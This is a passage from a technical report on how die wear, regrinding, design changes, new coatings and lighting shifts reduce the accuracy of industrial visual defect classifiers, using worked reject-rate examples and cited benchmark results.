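| 0.70 mm | 94.7% | 0.65 mm (2.1%) |
| 0.75 mm | almost 100% | 0.70 mm (0.03%) |
| 0.80 mm | 97.2% | 0.75 mm (2.8%) |

The network recognised the unworn punch every time. At smaller radii, the burr height and the marks the punch leaves on the part's face differ visibly from one radius to the next. From 0.55 mm upwards, the punch leaves hardly any marks, and Molitor and colleagues note that burr height levels off once wear is heavy. The burr also varies a lot around the edge of a single part.

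The accuracy is high, but all the test parts came from the same 16 punches as the training parts, with one punch for each radius. The network could have learned to identify a punch by a scratch peculiar to it instead of by its radius. It mostly confused similar radii, which suggests that it did use the wear, but confirming this would require testing it on parts from new punches.

The wear was also much heavier than many plants would allow. Fabricating & Metalworking (2019), another trade magazine, reports that experts recommend regrinding a punch when its edge radius reaches 0.1 mm, which is the second of the 16 radii. All the wear that Kumar Sundarajan and colleagues measured over 108,000 strokes falls between the first and second radii. In their table, rollover grew by about 3% of the sheet's 1 mm thickness, or 0.03 mm. Whether a camera can detect that change depends on its resolution.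 If a picture 4,000 pixels wide covers 200 mm of the part, each pixel covers 0.05 mm and the change is smaller than one pixel. If the picture covers 20 mm, the change is six pixels wide.

At least for heavy wear, pictures of parts from a worn punch differ systematically from pictures of parts from a sharp one, so a defect classifier receives different inputs as the punch wears. The experiment did not test how this affects the classifier's decisions. Molitor and colleagues labelled the images by radius, not as good or defective, and did not run a defect classifier over time. Their side view also shows burr height, which a camera looking straight down would miss, as in the earlier burr example.

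### Heat checking, soldering and erosion in die casting

In die casting, a machine forces molten metal into a closed steel die. Zabala Igartua's doctoral thesis *Prediction of Moulds Wear in High Pressure Die Casting and Plastic Injection Moulding* gives typical conditions for aluminium. The metal enters the die at 670 to 710 °C and at 30 to 100 metres per second. A second later the die's surface is at 400 to 450 °C, and a spray then cools it to 150 to 200 °C.

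Repeated heating and cooling of the die causes heat checking. The cooler steel beneath the hot surface restrains its expansion, so the surface deforms under compression. As it cools, the deformed layer comes under tension, and after enough cycles it cracks. Molten metal then fills the cracks, so each casting has a network of fine raised lines.

Soldering starts when the fast-moving metal washes the protective film of lubricant or coating off the die. *Formation of Die Soldering and the Influence of Alloying Elements* explains that the aluminium then reacts with the exposed steel to form a solid compound, and the casting no longer comes out cleanly. *Interface Reaction between Molten Al99.7 Aluminum Alloy and Various Tool Steels* adds that hard residues can stay on the die and mark later castings. According to Zabala Igartua, some sticking happens after only a few castings.

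Flowing metal erodes the die's steel, mainly near the gate where the metal enters. The die's surface recedes there, so the casting gets a raised, rough patch. Foundries use the term "washout" for the combined damage from erosion, soldering and corrosion. Field studies cited in *Surface Characteristics and Reliability Assessment of Duplex-Surface-Treated SKD61 Die-Casting Mold Steel* found that erosion and heat checking are the main limits on how long a die lasts.

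Zabala Igartua puts a common production run at 100,000 to 300,000 castings per die, although some dies fail after 5,000 to 25,000. In a survey for two European research projects, about 57% of dies failed prematurely. Plants express the wear limit as a number of castings. According to *Use of Maraging Steel 1.2709 for Implementing Parts of Pressure Mold Devices*, at this limit the castings go out of tolerance, or cracks in the mould leave marks that machining cannot remove.

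Plastic injection moulds also wear, mostly when the plastic contains glass fibres. The fibres scrape the steel where they flow along it and erode it where they hit it head-on. In Zabala Igartua's laboratory tests, plastics without fibres caused no measurable wear. As with die casting, the part copies the cavity, so a worn patch appears on every part the mould makes.

### Why wear causes both false rejects and escapes

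A mark from a worn die can look like a defect but be harmless, depending on how the casting's surface will be used. *Tooling for Die Casting* (2021), from the North American Die Casting Association (NADCA), includes a scale for grading heat checking, the cracks in a die that leave raised lines on castings. The user compares the die with two sets of photographs, one for the fine network and one for the larger cracks, and adds the two grades. If the surface will be polished or chrome-plated, a plant might stop using the die at a total of 6. If the buyer will never see the surface, the plant might continue until the total is above 14.

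Suppose a plant makes a hidden bracket and trains its classifier while the die is new. The only thin lines in the training images are cracks in defective castings, so the model learns to treat thin lines as a sign of a defect. Later, half of the good castings have harmless raised lines. If the model rejects 10% of these and still rejects 2% of the others, the overall false-reject rate rises from 2% to 6%. On the example line of 10,000 parts a day, false rejects rise from 198 to 594 a day.

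Escapes increase when an acceptable feature slowly grows into a defect. Suppose the burr limit is 0.05 mm and burr height is visible in the images. The good training parts, all from a sharp punch, have burrs of up to 0.02 mm, and the defective ones, from a badly chipped punch, have burrs of 0.10 mm or more. No training parts fall between these values, so the model can't learn where the limit lies. If it puts its boundary halfway, at 0.06 mm, and the burr grows by 0.001 mm every 1,000 strokes, the model will pass 10,000 defective parts as the burr goes from 0.05 to 0.06 mm.

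The defect may also occupy only a small part of the image. On the tin-plate die that made 120,000 parts, burrs changed little over the first 25,000 strokes. By the end, the burr on one part was 0.025 mm along a flat edge and 0.077 mm at a sharp corner. A model that relied mainly on the long flat edges would detect little wrong with that part.

An anomaly detector trained on parts from new tools would be more likely to flag both the growing burr and the harmless lines on the bracket.

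### Regrinding and the sawtooth pattern

When a punch wears, plants grind its face until the edge is sharp again, and the rollover, shiny band and burr go back towards their earlier values. Wear therefore rises slowly with the number of strokes, drops suddenly at each grinding and then rises slowly again, which makes it a case of recurring drift.

The time between regrinds varies greatly. If the edge radii that Kumar Sundarajan and colleagues measured kept growing at the same average rate, the fastest-wearing punch would reach a radius of 0.1 mm after about 220,000 strokes and the slowest after about 700,000. These figures are rough, because wear is not steady and a chip can force a regrind much sooner. At 10,000 parts a day, the punches would take about 22 and 70 days to reach that radius. On a press running without a break at 300 strokes a minute, the speed Molitor and colleagues used,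 they would take about 12 and 39 hours. Training images collected in one week may therefore cover several full cycles of wear and regrinding or only the start of one.

Regrinding does not bring back exactly the same images either. Fabricating & Metalworking says the die typically needs sharpening about half as often as the punch, so at every other regrind the plant combines a sharp punch with a partly worn die. The magazine also advises grinding off only about as much metal as the edge radius, for example 0.1 mm for a 0.1 mm radius. In the tin-plate study, wear extended about 0.2 mm up the side of the punch after only 750 strokes. Grinding 0.1 mm off that punch would leave some of the worn side in place, so the clearance would stay slightly wider than when the tool was new.

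Die-casting dies wear unevenly. Cleaning off soldered metal can restore one patch of a die within a shift. NADCA recommends building high-wear areas as separate inserts, which are cheaper to replace than the whole die. After a plant replaces an insert, the area of the casting it forms looks new, while the rest still shows the marks of an old die.

### Parallel dies and mould cavities

Many plants make the same part with several dies, or with one die that has several cavities and produces several parts at a time. The dies or cavities can be at different stages of wear. When the first tin-plate die exceeded its burr limit at 26,000 parts, the burrs from the other die had hardly changed. A camera inspecting parts from both would have captured a mixture of two kinds of image.

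An average false-reject rate can hide a problem in one cavity. Suppose a mould has eight cavities and the model rejects 2% of the good parts from seven of them but 20% from the eighth, which has a worn patch. The overall false-reject rate is 4.25%. A supervisor who sees only that figure might suspect the lighting or lower the model's sensitivity for all eight cavities, although seven are fine.

To separate them, the plant has to know which cavity made each part. NADCA's checklist for ordering a die includes an option to cast the cavity number into the part. If the camera can read that number, the software can track each cavity's reject rate and show that the eighth needs attention.

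## How part design changes break a trained classifier

Unlike die wear, a design change starts with a decision. An engineer moves a hole, a buyer switches to a cheaper coating, or a customer stops accepting long scratches. The change usually reaches the line on a particular day, so the drift is sudden. Somebody in the company knows about the change beforehand, but may not know that a classifier downstream depends on the old design.

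### New geometry

The General Motors software checks each stamped sheet against a list of expected holes. If a designer moves a hole by 20 mm and nobody updates the list, the software finds no hole in the old place and rejects every good sheet, which the plant notices within minutes. If the designer instead adds a hole that nobody puts on the list, good sheets still pass, but so do sheets that lack the new hole because its punch has broken. That defect could go unnoticed until someone tries to fit a bolt where the hole should be.

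Both revisions change *P*(*x*), because the images now contain different shapes. They also change *P*(*y* | *x*). An image of a sheet without the added hole should have been labeled good under the old drawing but should be labeled defective under the new one, so the drift caused by a new drawing is partly concept drift.

Software can also rely on position in a less obvious way, when the limits for acceptable marks vary across a part. The rules for Bosch's injector needles allow larger grinding marks in some regions than in others. If a revised needle were shorter and the regions stayed at their old pixel coordinates, the software would apply the looser limit to the wrong part of the needle.

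### New materials and coatings

A new coating mainly changes *P*(*x* | *y*), the appearance of good and defective parts, while the shape and specification stay the same. In the earlier example of matt and glossy steel, the training images included both finishes. A coating missing from the training images is harder to handle, because the model has no examples of flaws in it to learn from.

Classifiers often rely on texture and brightness. A scratch may appear as a dark line on bare metal but as a bright one on a black coating, where the metal shows through. A model that has seen only dark scratches could pass the scratched coated part. The opposite error, rejecting good parts, occurs when the new surface is naturally rough and the model associates roughness with damage.

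Even a slight change in appearance can matter, because the threshold stays where the engineer set it. On the example line of 10,000 parts a day, suppose the new coating lowers every score by half a standard deviation, which has the same effect as raising the threshold. Escapes rise from 5 to 13 a day and false rejects fall from 198 to about 50, so the review station has less work even though the inspection is worse. *Prior Availability in Industrial Visual Sim-to-Real* (2026), a review, warns that general-purpose image features may be good enough for coarse recognition but not for calibrated inspection thresholds.

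### Changed acceptance limits

A new acceptance limit is the clearest case of concept drift, because identical images receive new labels. Suppose the customer in the earlier example lowers the scratch limit from 0.5 to 0.3 mm, and 60 of the good parts made on the example line each day have scratches between those lengths, all of which the model passes. Defective parts then rise from 100 to 160 a day. The model still catches 95 of them, so recall drops from 95% to 59%, while the line still rejects 293 parts a day. If the customer loosens the limit instead, the model keeps rejecting parts that are now acceptable.

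Saito, Kamiya and Hotta (2026), in *Novel Anomaly Detection Scenarios and Evaluation Metrics*, tested both loosening and tightening the limit on acceptable flaws, using MVTec AD, a public collection of images of good and defective products. To loosen the limit for metal grids, they added half the images of broken grids to the training set as good parts and counted the other half as good in the test. To tighten a limit, they generated artificial minor flaws to represent ones that had once been acceptable. The test isolates the effect of changing a label, although customers are unlikely to start accepting broken grids.

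Saito and colleagues rightly note that a model cannot learn a new definition of a defect without new labels. Their claim that research on concept drift mostly deals with changed data, not changed definitions, is too sweeping, because concept drift in the narrower sense is a change in *P*(*y* | *x*). The training set in their loosening test includes examples of the newly accepted parts, but a plant that changes the drawing and keeps its old model has not trained it on such examples.

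The work needed for the correction depends on where the limit is stored. Bosch's rules give the limit in pixels, so an engineer can tighten it by editing a number, provided the model outlines smaller marks reliably. In a classifier trained only on the labels "good" and "defective", the limit exists only in those labels, so someone has to measure the scratches in the old images and relabel the ones between the old and new limits. Moving the score threshold is a poor substitute, because the score reflects resemblance to defective examples and need not rise with the length of a scratch.

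Limits can also be vague to begin with. *PB-IAD* (Hofmann, Scheck and colleagues, 2025) notes that people may disagree about whether a scratch or streak is pronounced enough to count as a defect. A new labeller could therefore shift the limit without anyone changing a document.

### New variants on the same line

When a plant adds a second variant to a line, *P*(*x*) becomes a mixture of old and new images. This is covariate shift if a given image would get the same label for either variant. But the labels can differ if, for example, one bracket is hidden inside a car and the other is visible and has a stricter scratch limit. The two may look identical in a close-up of the surface, so the probability that the image shows a defective part depends on the proportion of each bracket the line is making.

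Engineers can avoid this by giving the software the part number and setting a threshold for each variant. Bad parts can still escape if the line switches to the visible bracket while the software keeps the hidden bracket's threshold. The reverse mistake produces false rejects.

### How well models judge unfamiliar parts

*A Dataset and Baseline for Deep Learning-Based Visual Quality Inspection in Remanufacturing* measures how much a model's score depends on having seen similar parts. The researchers dismantled two defective car gearboxes, an automatic from a BMW and a six-speed manual from a Mini. They selected 46 components, including gear wheels, splines and synchronizer parts (which match the speeds of shaft and gear before a gear change). They photographed each component tooth by tooth and cut the photos into small patches. The final dataset has 15,588 patches, each labelled as acceptable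 or not. Light scratches and small, isolated pits counted as acceptable.

They then divided the images into training and test sets in four ways. A random split put patches from the same gear in both sets. The other three splits held out one side of a component's teeth, whole part numbers, or an entire component type. In the last case, a model might have to classify synchronizer rings without having trained on any. Gear wheels, which make up about 71% of the images, always stayed in the training set.

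On the random split, every fully trained network had an average F1 score above 96%. On unseen component types, the averages were between 63% and 71%. A model that rejected everything would score 67% on a test set with equal numbers of good and defective images. This comparison is rough because the balance differs between component types, but it suggests that the networks had learned little that applied to new types. Larger networks did no better.

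The researchers suspect that part of the problem is that the network learns to recognise the component and ignore its condition. This shortcut can work well in training because only about 22% of the synchronizer ring and cone images show acceptable surfaces. A new variant could then cause false rejects if it resembles a mostly defective component, or escapes if it resembles a mostly good one.

They examined individual mistakes using heat maps of the image regions that influenced the network's decision. On the worn casting described earlier, the network reacted to harmless roughness. The map for another misjudged component showed little reaction anywhere, so the network may not have recognised the wear at all.

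They also changed the training to push the network's embeddings (the lists of numbers it uses to represent images) of acceptable and unacceptable surfaces further apart. This raised one network's average on unseen types from about 71% to 76%. Most of the gain came from synchronizer bodies, and the network still did poorly on splines.

Going from gear wheels to synchronizer rings is a bigger change than most design revisions. Testing on part numbers held out of training is closer to an ordinary revision, and it lowered the scores less. All the images come from two gearboxes, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere.

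Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype-Guided Dynamic Domain Modulation and a Large-Scale Multi-SKU Benchmark*, studied the smaller differences between shampoo bottle variants. They trained models on 38 variants and tested them on 10 others, with the same seven types of defect in both groups. Their own model estimates which familiar bottles a new one resembles and adjusts its processing accordingly. It found 67.7% of the defects, the highest recall of the 23 models they compared, but only 38.3% of the defects it reported were real and correctly located. Some of these errors would probably occur on familiar bottles too, so the figures do not show how much the new designs reduced accuracy.

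Recent general-purpose models transfer better, but they still need testing. *IndusAgent* (2026) describes a model that can crop, enhance and measure regions of an image before classifying it. On product categories absent from its training, it reached a mean balanced accuracy of 83.5% over five benchmarks. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of good parts passed. If both were 83.5% on the example line, the model would reject about 1,630 good parts a day and pass 16 or 17 defective ones.

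### Change control and requalification

Carmakers and their suppliers already have procedures for design changes. In an engineering change notice, the design department tells everyone affected that a drawing, material or process will change and when. ISO 9001, the general quality-management standard, requires companies to control changes during design and production. According to Techniques de l'Ingénieur (2018), a French technical publisher, the automotive standard IATF 16949 adds documented approval of design changes where the customer requires it.

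Suppliers also go through production part approval, in which they send the customer sample parts, measurements and documents to show that their process can make the part correctly. A checklist from the factory software company Plex (2026) states that "Changes trigger resubmission". It also ties the analysis of measuring equipment to the control plan, which lists how the plant checks each feature of a part.

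A plant can include a defect classifier in this system by listing the model's version in the control plan, along with the part revision and acceptance limits its labels are based on. Any change to those entries should trigger requalification. An engineer collects parts made to the new design, measures them with a gauge, runs them past the camera and recalculates recall and the false-reject rate for each variant.

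Finding enough defective parts is the difficult step. The model has to catch 59 out of 59 defective parts to show with 95% confidence that its recall is at least 95%. If 1% of parts are defective, the factory would have to sort through about 5,900 parts to find that many. Planting defects is quicker, but it shows only that the model catches flaws like the planted ones.

The engineer should also look at each measure separately. *Cross-Scenario Industrial Defect Detection via Domain-Robust Training and Metric-Aligned Selection* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2026) compared a circuit-board model's local validation score with its result on a competition test covering unfamiliar production conditions. The overall score fell only from 0.596 to 0.564, but the component for locating defects fell from 0.826 to 0.489, and the component for separating clean boards from defective ones rose from 0.543 to 0.696.

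### Changes that slip past the procedure

Change-control procedures fail if nobody lists the classifier as affected. Suppose a customer tightens a scratch limit, and the change notice names the drawing, the gauge and the inspectors' instruction sheet. The control plan's entry, "100% visual inspection by camera", is still true, so nobody edits it. The company has followed its procedure, but the classifier still applies the old limit.

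Engineers may also consider a change too minor to affect inspection, as a packaging department might if it regarded a new label as purely cosmetic. When Li and colleagues assembled their bottle images, they treated bottles with different label descriptions or package weights as different variants, because such differences can alter how the same defect looks.

A supplier may change a part without notifying the customer. Control Design's *How to solve the SKU changeover bottleneck with a self-learning vision system*, by Srivatsav Nambi of the inspection vendor Elementary ML, mentions plants that have to retune thresholds after a supplier changes a surface finish within the specification. Because the finish still meets the specification, the supplier may see nothing to report. The change is then missing from the customer's records and can be detected only from the parts or their images. But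 a model may not flag it. Hofmann and colleagues describe a subtle colour change that first appears with a new batch, which a general-purpose model might accept because its training emphasised more visible flaws such as scratches.

### Set-up from a few good parts

Some vendors now say their systems need very little data for a new product. Ubergizmo's *Factory AI That Learns From Good Parts, Not Defect Photos* (2026) reports that A.I.MATICS claims to set up inspection of a new electronics part from three to five good samples, in about four hours instead of 72. Elementary ML's approach learns what a normal part looks like from live production within minutes, then keeps the model fixed until someone approves an update.

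Nambi writes that some lines run a variant for only four to six hours, while collecting images and training a conventional model takes at least one or two hours. Faster set-up lets the plant inspect parts that it would otherwise ship unchecked.

A successful set-up is weak evidence of accuracy. If the system passes five new good parts, the true false-reject rate could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. Showing that it is below 2% takes 149 good parts without a single rejection. A.I.MATICS reports up to 75,000 inspections a day at a plant in Vietnam, where a false-reject rate of 1% would mean about 750 good parts rejected daily. Five parts from the same hour also don't show how the system performs on other dies, material batches or cavities, and testing only good parts cannot measure recall, the share of defective parts the system catches.

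A system that learns from live production also treats whatever the line consistently produces as normal, including defects. If a chipped punch marks every part during the first minutes of learning, the system accepts the mark as part of the normal pattern.

Lee (2026), in *Deciding Without Pointing*, gives an independent indication of how much images of good parts can help. He tested Clef-flash, a general model that receives the product's name and a question about defects but no earlier images of the product. Averaged over the products, it scored a random defective image higher than a random good one 92.4% of the time on MVTec AD and 66.8% of the time on the newer MVTec AD 2. Guessing would give 50%. Using thirty good images to set the threshold raised recall on MVTec AD from 43.6% to 71.2%, with 3.6% of good parts rejected. This is a large improvement for little effort, but the model still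 missed 29% of the defective parts.

Good samples also cannot show how much damage the customer will accept. Five flawless connectors would pass whether the scratch limit was 0.3 mm or 0.5 mm, so the plant still needs parts with scratches above and below the limit to check that the system applies it correctly.

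## How much accuracy is lost in measured cases

Abbassi and colleagues describe the two best documented failures of inspection models in a plant. Their models for printed popsicle sticks and glass bottles both passed validation. During on-site testing, the stick model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, dropped from 93.2% to 45.7%, and the bottle model's dropped from 93.3% to 76.6%.

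### A damaged printer and a new mark on bottles

The defective sticks in the training images had pale prints, off-centre text or logos with parts missing. Slight damage to the printer's ink dispenser then caused smudges, and no training image had shown ink where there should be none. Experts who reviewed the production images found that most of those the model classified correctly also had other faults it could already recognise, such as off-centre text. The model had much more difficulty with a smudge on an otherwise good print.

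On the bottle line, the camera's exposure setting did not suit the light in the plant, so the images differed in brightness from the training images. The line also began to produce bottles with an open mark in the body, while the training defects had been broken necks and cracked bottoms. The model was right on only about half of the bottles with the new mark. The overall score does not separate the loss due to the light from the loss due to the mark.

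The table also shows the share of images each model judged correctly, calculated from the published shares of right and wrong predictions. A prediction counts as "confident" if it scores above a cut-off that the researchers chose for each model.

| | Sticks, validation | Sticks, production | Bottles, validation | Bottles, production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 score | 93.2% | 45.7% | 93.3% | 76.6% |
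| Images judged correctly | 94.6% | 76.3% | 93.6% | 67.3% |
| Wrong and confident | 3.3% | 16.6% | 3.8% | 30.5% |
| Wrong and not confident | 2.1% | 7.1% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| All predictions that were not confident | 9.2% | 17.7% | 4.3% | 4.0% |

The stick model had the lower F1 score, but the bottle model made more errors. F1 doesn't count good parts that the model passes, so it can be very low when few parts are defective. If defective prints are the positive class, the stick model correctly rejected only about 36 of the 356 production images and misjudged about 84. Its recall would be 30% if all 84 errors were escapes and 100% if all were false rejects. It seems more likely that most were escapes, because the trouble came from an unfamiliar defect.

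These figures show how badly a model can fail after passing validation, but not how often this happens or how long it takes. Abbassi and colleagues were testing a retraining method, so they deliberately collected images from periods when the models were doing badly. They had 356 images of sticks and 455 of bottles, and a line making 10,000 parts a day around the clock produces that many parts in about an hour.

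### Most of the wrong predictions were confident

A model's confidence is the probability it gives to the label it chooses. If confidence dropped whenever the model was wrong, a plant could send low-confidence parts to a person and trust the model's labels for the rest.

Abbassi and colleagues first corrected the models' overconfident probabilities by temperature scaling. This method divides the network's raw outputs *z* by a number *T* before converting them into probabilities:

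*p*<sub>i</sub> = exp(*z*<sub>i</sub>/*T*) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(*z*<sub>j</sub>/*T*)

If the raw outputs are 4 for "defective" and 0 for "good", the confidence is 98% at *T* = 1 and 88% at *T* = 2. The researchers chose *T* on the validation images to bring confidence as close as possible to the share of correct predictions. They then discarded predictions whose confidence was below a cut-off, the lowest at which the model reached an F1 score of 95% on the validation images. The cut-off was 0.79 for sticks and 0.58 for bottles. The cut-off for bottles was lenient because, with only two labels, the chosen one always has a probability of at least 0.5.

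In production, wrong predictions that passed this filter rose about fivefold for sticks, from 3.3% to 16.6% of all images. For bottles they rose about eightfold, from 3.8% to 30.5%, although the paper describes this as a tenfold increase.

The bottle model's error rate rose from about 6% to 33%, while the share of its predictions below the confidence cut-off fell from 4.3% to 4.0%. Anyone monitoring that share would have seen a slight improvement. For sticks, the share below the cut-off roughly doubled, which might have prompted someone to investigate, but 70% of the wrong predictions still passed the cut-off.

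Abbassi and colleagues also built a filter that compares each new image with the original ones and flags it if it looks too different. The filter flagged 59% of the bottle images. The model was right on about 58% of the flagged images and 81% of the others. Even on the images that weren't flagged, its error rate was about three times its validation error rate.

### Calibration over 36 months of sensor data

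Jourdan and colleagues tested whether confidence stays reliable over a longer period. They used measurements from an industrial test rig at the University of California San Diego, where 16 sensors recorded which of six gases was present. The dataset covers 13,910 runs over 36 months, during which the sensors aged and outside conditions changed.

The researchers trained each model on a random half of the data from the first 10 months and validated it on the other half. They then tested it on the remaining 26 months without retraining. They compared support vector machines, decision trees, nearest-neighbour models, random forests and several kinds of neural network, and repeated every experiment ten times.

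To measure the reliability of the confidence values, they used the expected calibration error. The usual way to compute it is to sort the predictions into groups *b* with similar confidence and average the gaps between confidence and accuracy:

ECE = Σ<sub>b</sub> (*n*<sub>b</sub>/*n*) |accuracy<sub>b</sub> − confidence<sub>b</sub>|

Here *n*<sub>b</sub> is the number of predictions in a group and *n* is the total. If a model is 95% confident in each of 1,000 predictions, the error is zero when 950 are right and 25 percentage points when 700 are right.

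Every model had a low calibration error on the validation data. On the later data, every model's accuracy fell strongly and most models' calibration became much worse. Jourdan and colleagues plot these results without stating the values, so the direction of the change is clearer than its size. Random forests, which here averaged the answers of 100 decision trees, kept the best calibration, followed by support vector machines and groups of ten neural networks. The researchers suggest that each member of a group overfits to different aspects of the training data, so the members disagree more on drifted data and their average confidence drops.

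Good calibration in validation therefore did not guarantee good calibration later, which agrees with the bottle case. But these were gas measurements, not images of parts, and ageing sensors are more like a camera with a deteriorating lens than a wearing die. *Addressing Concept Drift in Machine Learning-Based Monitoring of Manufacturing Processes* (Jourdan, 2024) comes closer to die wear with a milling dataset in which the machine's components aged between runs, though it also uses sensor signals. Jourdan warns that machine operators cannot easily notice when a model gets worse.

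### Anomaly detectors under different lighting

Benchmarks can isolate the effect of a single change, which is hard to do on a production line. But *Industrial Anomaly Detection with Domain Shift* (2023) found no earlier industrial anomaly-detection dataset with a deliberate shift between training and test images. It introduced one, AeBAD, which uses photographs of aero-engine blades.

*The MVTec AD 2 Dataset* (Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues, 2025) presents more than 8,000 images in eight inspection scenarios, including transparent objects and extremely small defects, photographed under several kinds of lighting. According to MVTec, the machine-vision company that hosts the data, two hidden test sets show the same scenes, but one varies the lighting. Any difference in a detector's scores between the two sets therefore comes from the lighting rather than the parts.

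The main score, AU-PRO, measures how much of each defective region the detector marks. It averages over thresholds at which the detector wrongly marks at most a set share of defect-free pixels, here 5%. *Reproducing INP-Former* (Liang and Osorio Rivera, 2026) tests this recent detector on both hidden sets and lists published results for two others. INP-Former summarises the normal appearance of each image in a few "prototypes", and the paper tests it with one and with six.

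| Detector | Regular light | Varied light | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientAD-S | 30.8% | 19.2% | 38% |
| PatchCore | 28.8% | 26.0% | 10% |
| INP-Former, one prototype | 37.1% | 34.0% | 9% |
| INP-Former, six prototypes | 34.5% | 28.5% | 18% |

*SuperAD* (2025) reports an even larger relative loss, 51.1%, for a detector called MSFlow. The same change in lighting lowered another detector's score by less than a tenth. EfficientAD-S scored higher than PatchCore under regular light but lower under varied light, so a plant that compared the two only under regular light could have picked the less robust one.

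AU-PRO measures how well the detector finds the defective pixels, while a factory mainly needs to know whether to reject the part. For that decision, researchers usually report AUROC, the probability that a random defective image gets a higher score than a random good one. Guessing gives 50%. Liang and Osorio Rivera found that lighting changed INP-Former's average AUROC by −6.7 to +1.1 points, leaving out one condition that covered a single product. These figures are noisy because they come from one training run and each product had only 4 to 12 good images per condition.

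INP-Former's AUROC was 99.7% on the older MVTec AD images and 63.4% on the new dataset, whose inspection tasks are harder. Liang and Osorio Rivera trained the model separately on each dataset, so the difference is not a loss from drift.

### Moved parts, shadows and new backgrounds

Pemula, Zhang and Dabeer (2025), in *Robust AD*, changed more than the lighting. They photographed metal parts, piles of packets and printed circuit boards, and then took further pictures after moving or rotating the objects, casting shadows on them or changing the background. PatchCore, which compares small patches of a new image with stored patches from good ones, had these AUROC scores:

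| Condition | Metal parts | Packets | Circuit boards |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 87.9% | almost 100% | 96.3% |
| Different lighting | 96.6% | 95.9% | 73.9% |
| Moved | 89.5% | 61.7% (also rotated) | 67.2% |
| Rotated | 88.3% | | 68.5% |
| Shadows | | 84.3% | 46.7% |
| Different distance | 80.9% | 75.3% | |
| Different background | 74.9% and 83.5% | 51.2% | |

The average accuracy loss, with improvements counted as zero, was 4 points for metal parts, 26 for packets and 29 for circuit boards. Moving a circuit board lowered accuracy by 29 points, while moving a metal part didn't lower it at all. A plant therefore can't apply a loss measured on one product to another.

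Some of the results for circuit boards look odd. Another detector, PaDiM, fell from almost 100% to 10.4% under different lighting, meaning that it scored good boards as more defective than defective ones in about nine comparisons out of ten. A detector that could no longer recognise defects would score about 50%. The good and defective boards in that test probably differed in some other way, such as the time of day they were photographed, so the lighting may not explain the whole drop.

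*Visual Prompting Meets Feature Reconstruction-Based Anomaly Detection with Dual-Teacher Supervision* (2026) reports that pasting random textures behind the objects in MVTec AD lowered scores by 1.7 to 16 points. Few factories will see backgrounds change that way. *Visual Anomaly Detection under Complex View-Illumination Interplay* (2025) offers a more realistic test, with 120 photographs of each object taken from several angles and under ten kinds of light. *NFAD* (2026) still describes anomaly detection under such changes as comparatively underexplored.

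### Why a benchmark can understate the loss

AUROC is calculated across all thresholds, so it can stay the same while errors rise at the fixed threshold a production line uses. Suppose new lighting raises the scores of good and defective parts on the example line by one standard deviation. Defective parts still score higher than good ones as often as before, so AUROC stays at 99.6%. But if the plant keeps its threshold, false rejects rise from 198 to about 1,450 a day. If the scores fell instead, escapes would rise, as with the new coating described earlier.

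A small difference in AUROC can also go with a large difference in usefulness. *Beyond Academic Benchmarks* (Baitieva, Bouaouni et al., 2025), by researchers at Intel and the car-parts supplier Valeo, therefore reports the share of good parts that a detector passes when its threshold lets 2% of defective parts through. On VisA, a dataset with defects made in a laboratory, PatchCore had an AUROC of 90.3% and passed 56.3% of the good parts. On VAD, which has more than 20 types of real production defect, its AUROC was 88.0%, but it passed only 16.5% of the good parts. At that rate, the example line would reject about 8,270 good parts a day.

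This comparison is between datasets, not of a model's performance before and after a change. Still, it suggests that a plant should count the extra false rejects and escapes at its own threshold before dismissing a drop of two or three AUROC points under new lighting.

### The missing record of a die's whole life

None of these studies follows one defect classifier from a new die to a worn-out one. The lighting benchmarks use different images of the same parts, whereas wear changes the parts themselves. The punch experiments by Molitor and colleagues and by Kumar Sundarajan and colleagues measured wear without running a defect classifier. Abbassi and colleagues ran classifiers in production, but their only case of deteriorating equipment was the smudged sticks, which came from a sudden printer fault.

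A proper study would keep the model and threshold fixed, record the stroke count and every regrind, and measure parts the model accepted as well as those it rejected. If 1% of parts are defective, finding 100 defective ones by random sampling at each of ten stages of wear would mean measuring about 100,000 parts. Manufacturers also have little reason to publish how many defective parts they shipped.

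Early wear may be especially hard for a classifier to detect, because a burr that has just passed its limit is a very small defect. Liang and Osorio Rivera measured detection of the 250 smallest defects in MVTec AD, using a threshold two standard deviations above the average score of good images. INP-Former caught only 63.6% of them, although its AUROC on the whole dataset was 99.7%. Those were new defects on unworn products, so the figure is only a rough guide to how a classifier might handle a growing burr.

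Without such a study, a claim that inspection models lose a fixed percentage of their accuracy in six months is marketing, unless the vendor names the plant and the accuracy measure and explains how someone checked the parts' true condition. Months are also a poor unit for die wear. At the wear rates estimated earlier, six months could include more than 300 regrinds on a fast press running nonstop, but only two on a slower line with a durable punch.

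## Why the inspection records can look normal while defects escape

A plant's own records cannot replace the missing study of a die's whole life, because the review station checks only rejected parts. Sun, Al Kontar and colleagues (2023) describe this arrangement in *A Continual Learning Framework for Adaptive Defect Classification and Inspection*. Parts that trigger an alarm get a correct label at a "double-check" station, and the other parts get no label.

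The labelling is therefore one-sided, and the plant counts its false rejects but not its escapes. On the example line of 10,000 parts a day, with a recall of 95%, the full picture is:

| | Defective | Good | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | *a* = 95 | *b* = 198 | 293 |
| Accepted | *c* = 5 | *d* = 9,702 | 9,707 |

The plant knows *a*, *b* and the sum *c* + *d*, but not *c* or *d* separately.

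### What the review station can measure

Precision is *a*/(*a* + *b*), and the plant knows both numbers. The false-reject rate is *b*/(*b* + *d*). The plant doesn't know *d*, but this barely affects the rate while defects are rare. The rate is 2.0% with 5 escapes and would be 2.1% with 500.

Recall is *a*/(*a* + *c*), and *c* is unknown. The records are consistent with any value of *c* from 0 to 9,707, so recall could be anywhere from 100% down to 1%.

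Collecting the same records for longer does not help. Let *π* be the share of parts that are defective, *r* the recall and *f* the false-reject rate. The review station measures two quantities:

confirmed defects per part made = *πr*

false rejects per part made = (1 − *π*)*f*

These two equations have three unknowns. A line with 1% defective parts and 95% recall produces 0.95 confirmed defects per 100 parts, and so does a line with 1.9% defective parts and 50% recall. More data gives a more precise estimate of the product *πr* but cannot separate the two factors. The label-shift formula given earlier takes recall from the validation test, so it doesn't help when recall is in doubt.

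All this assumes, as Sun and colleagues do, that the reviewer is always right. If the reviewer mistakenly clears a tenth of the defective parts, nine or ten a day go back to the line and are recorded as false rejects, which is more than the model itself lets through on a normal day.

### A worn die with an unchanged reject count

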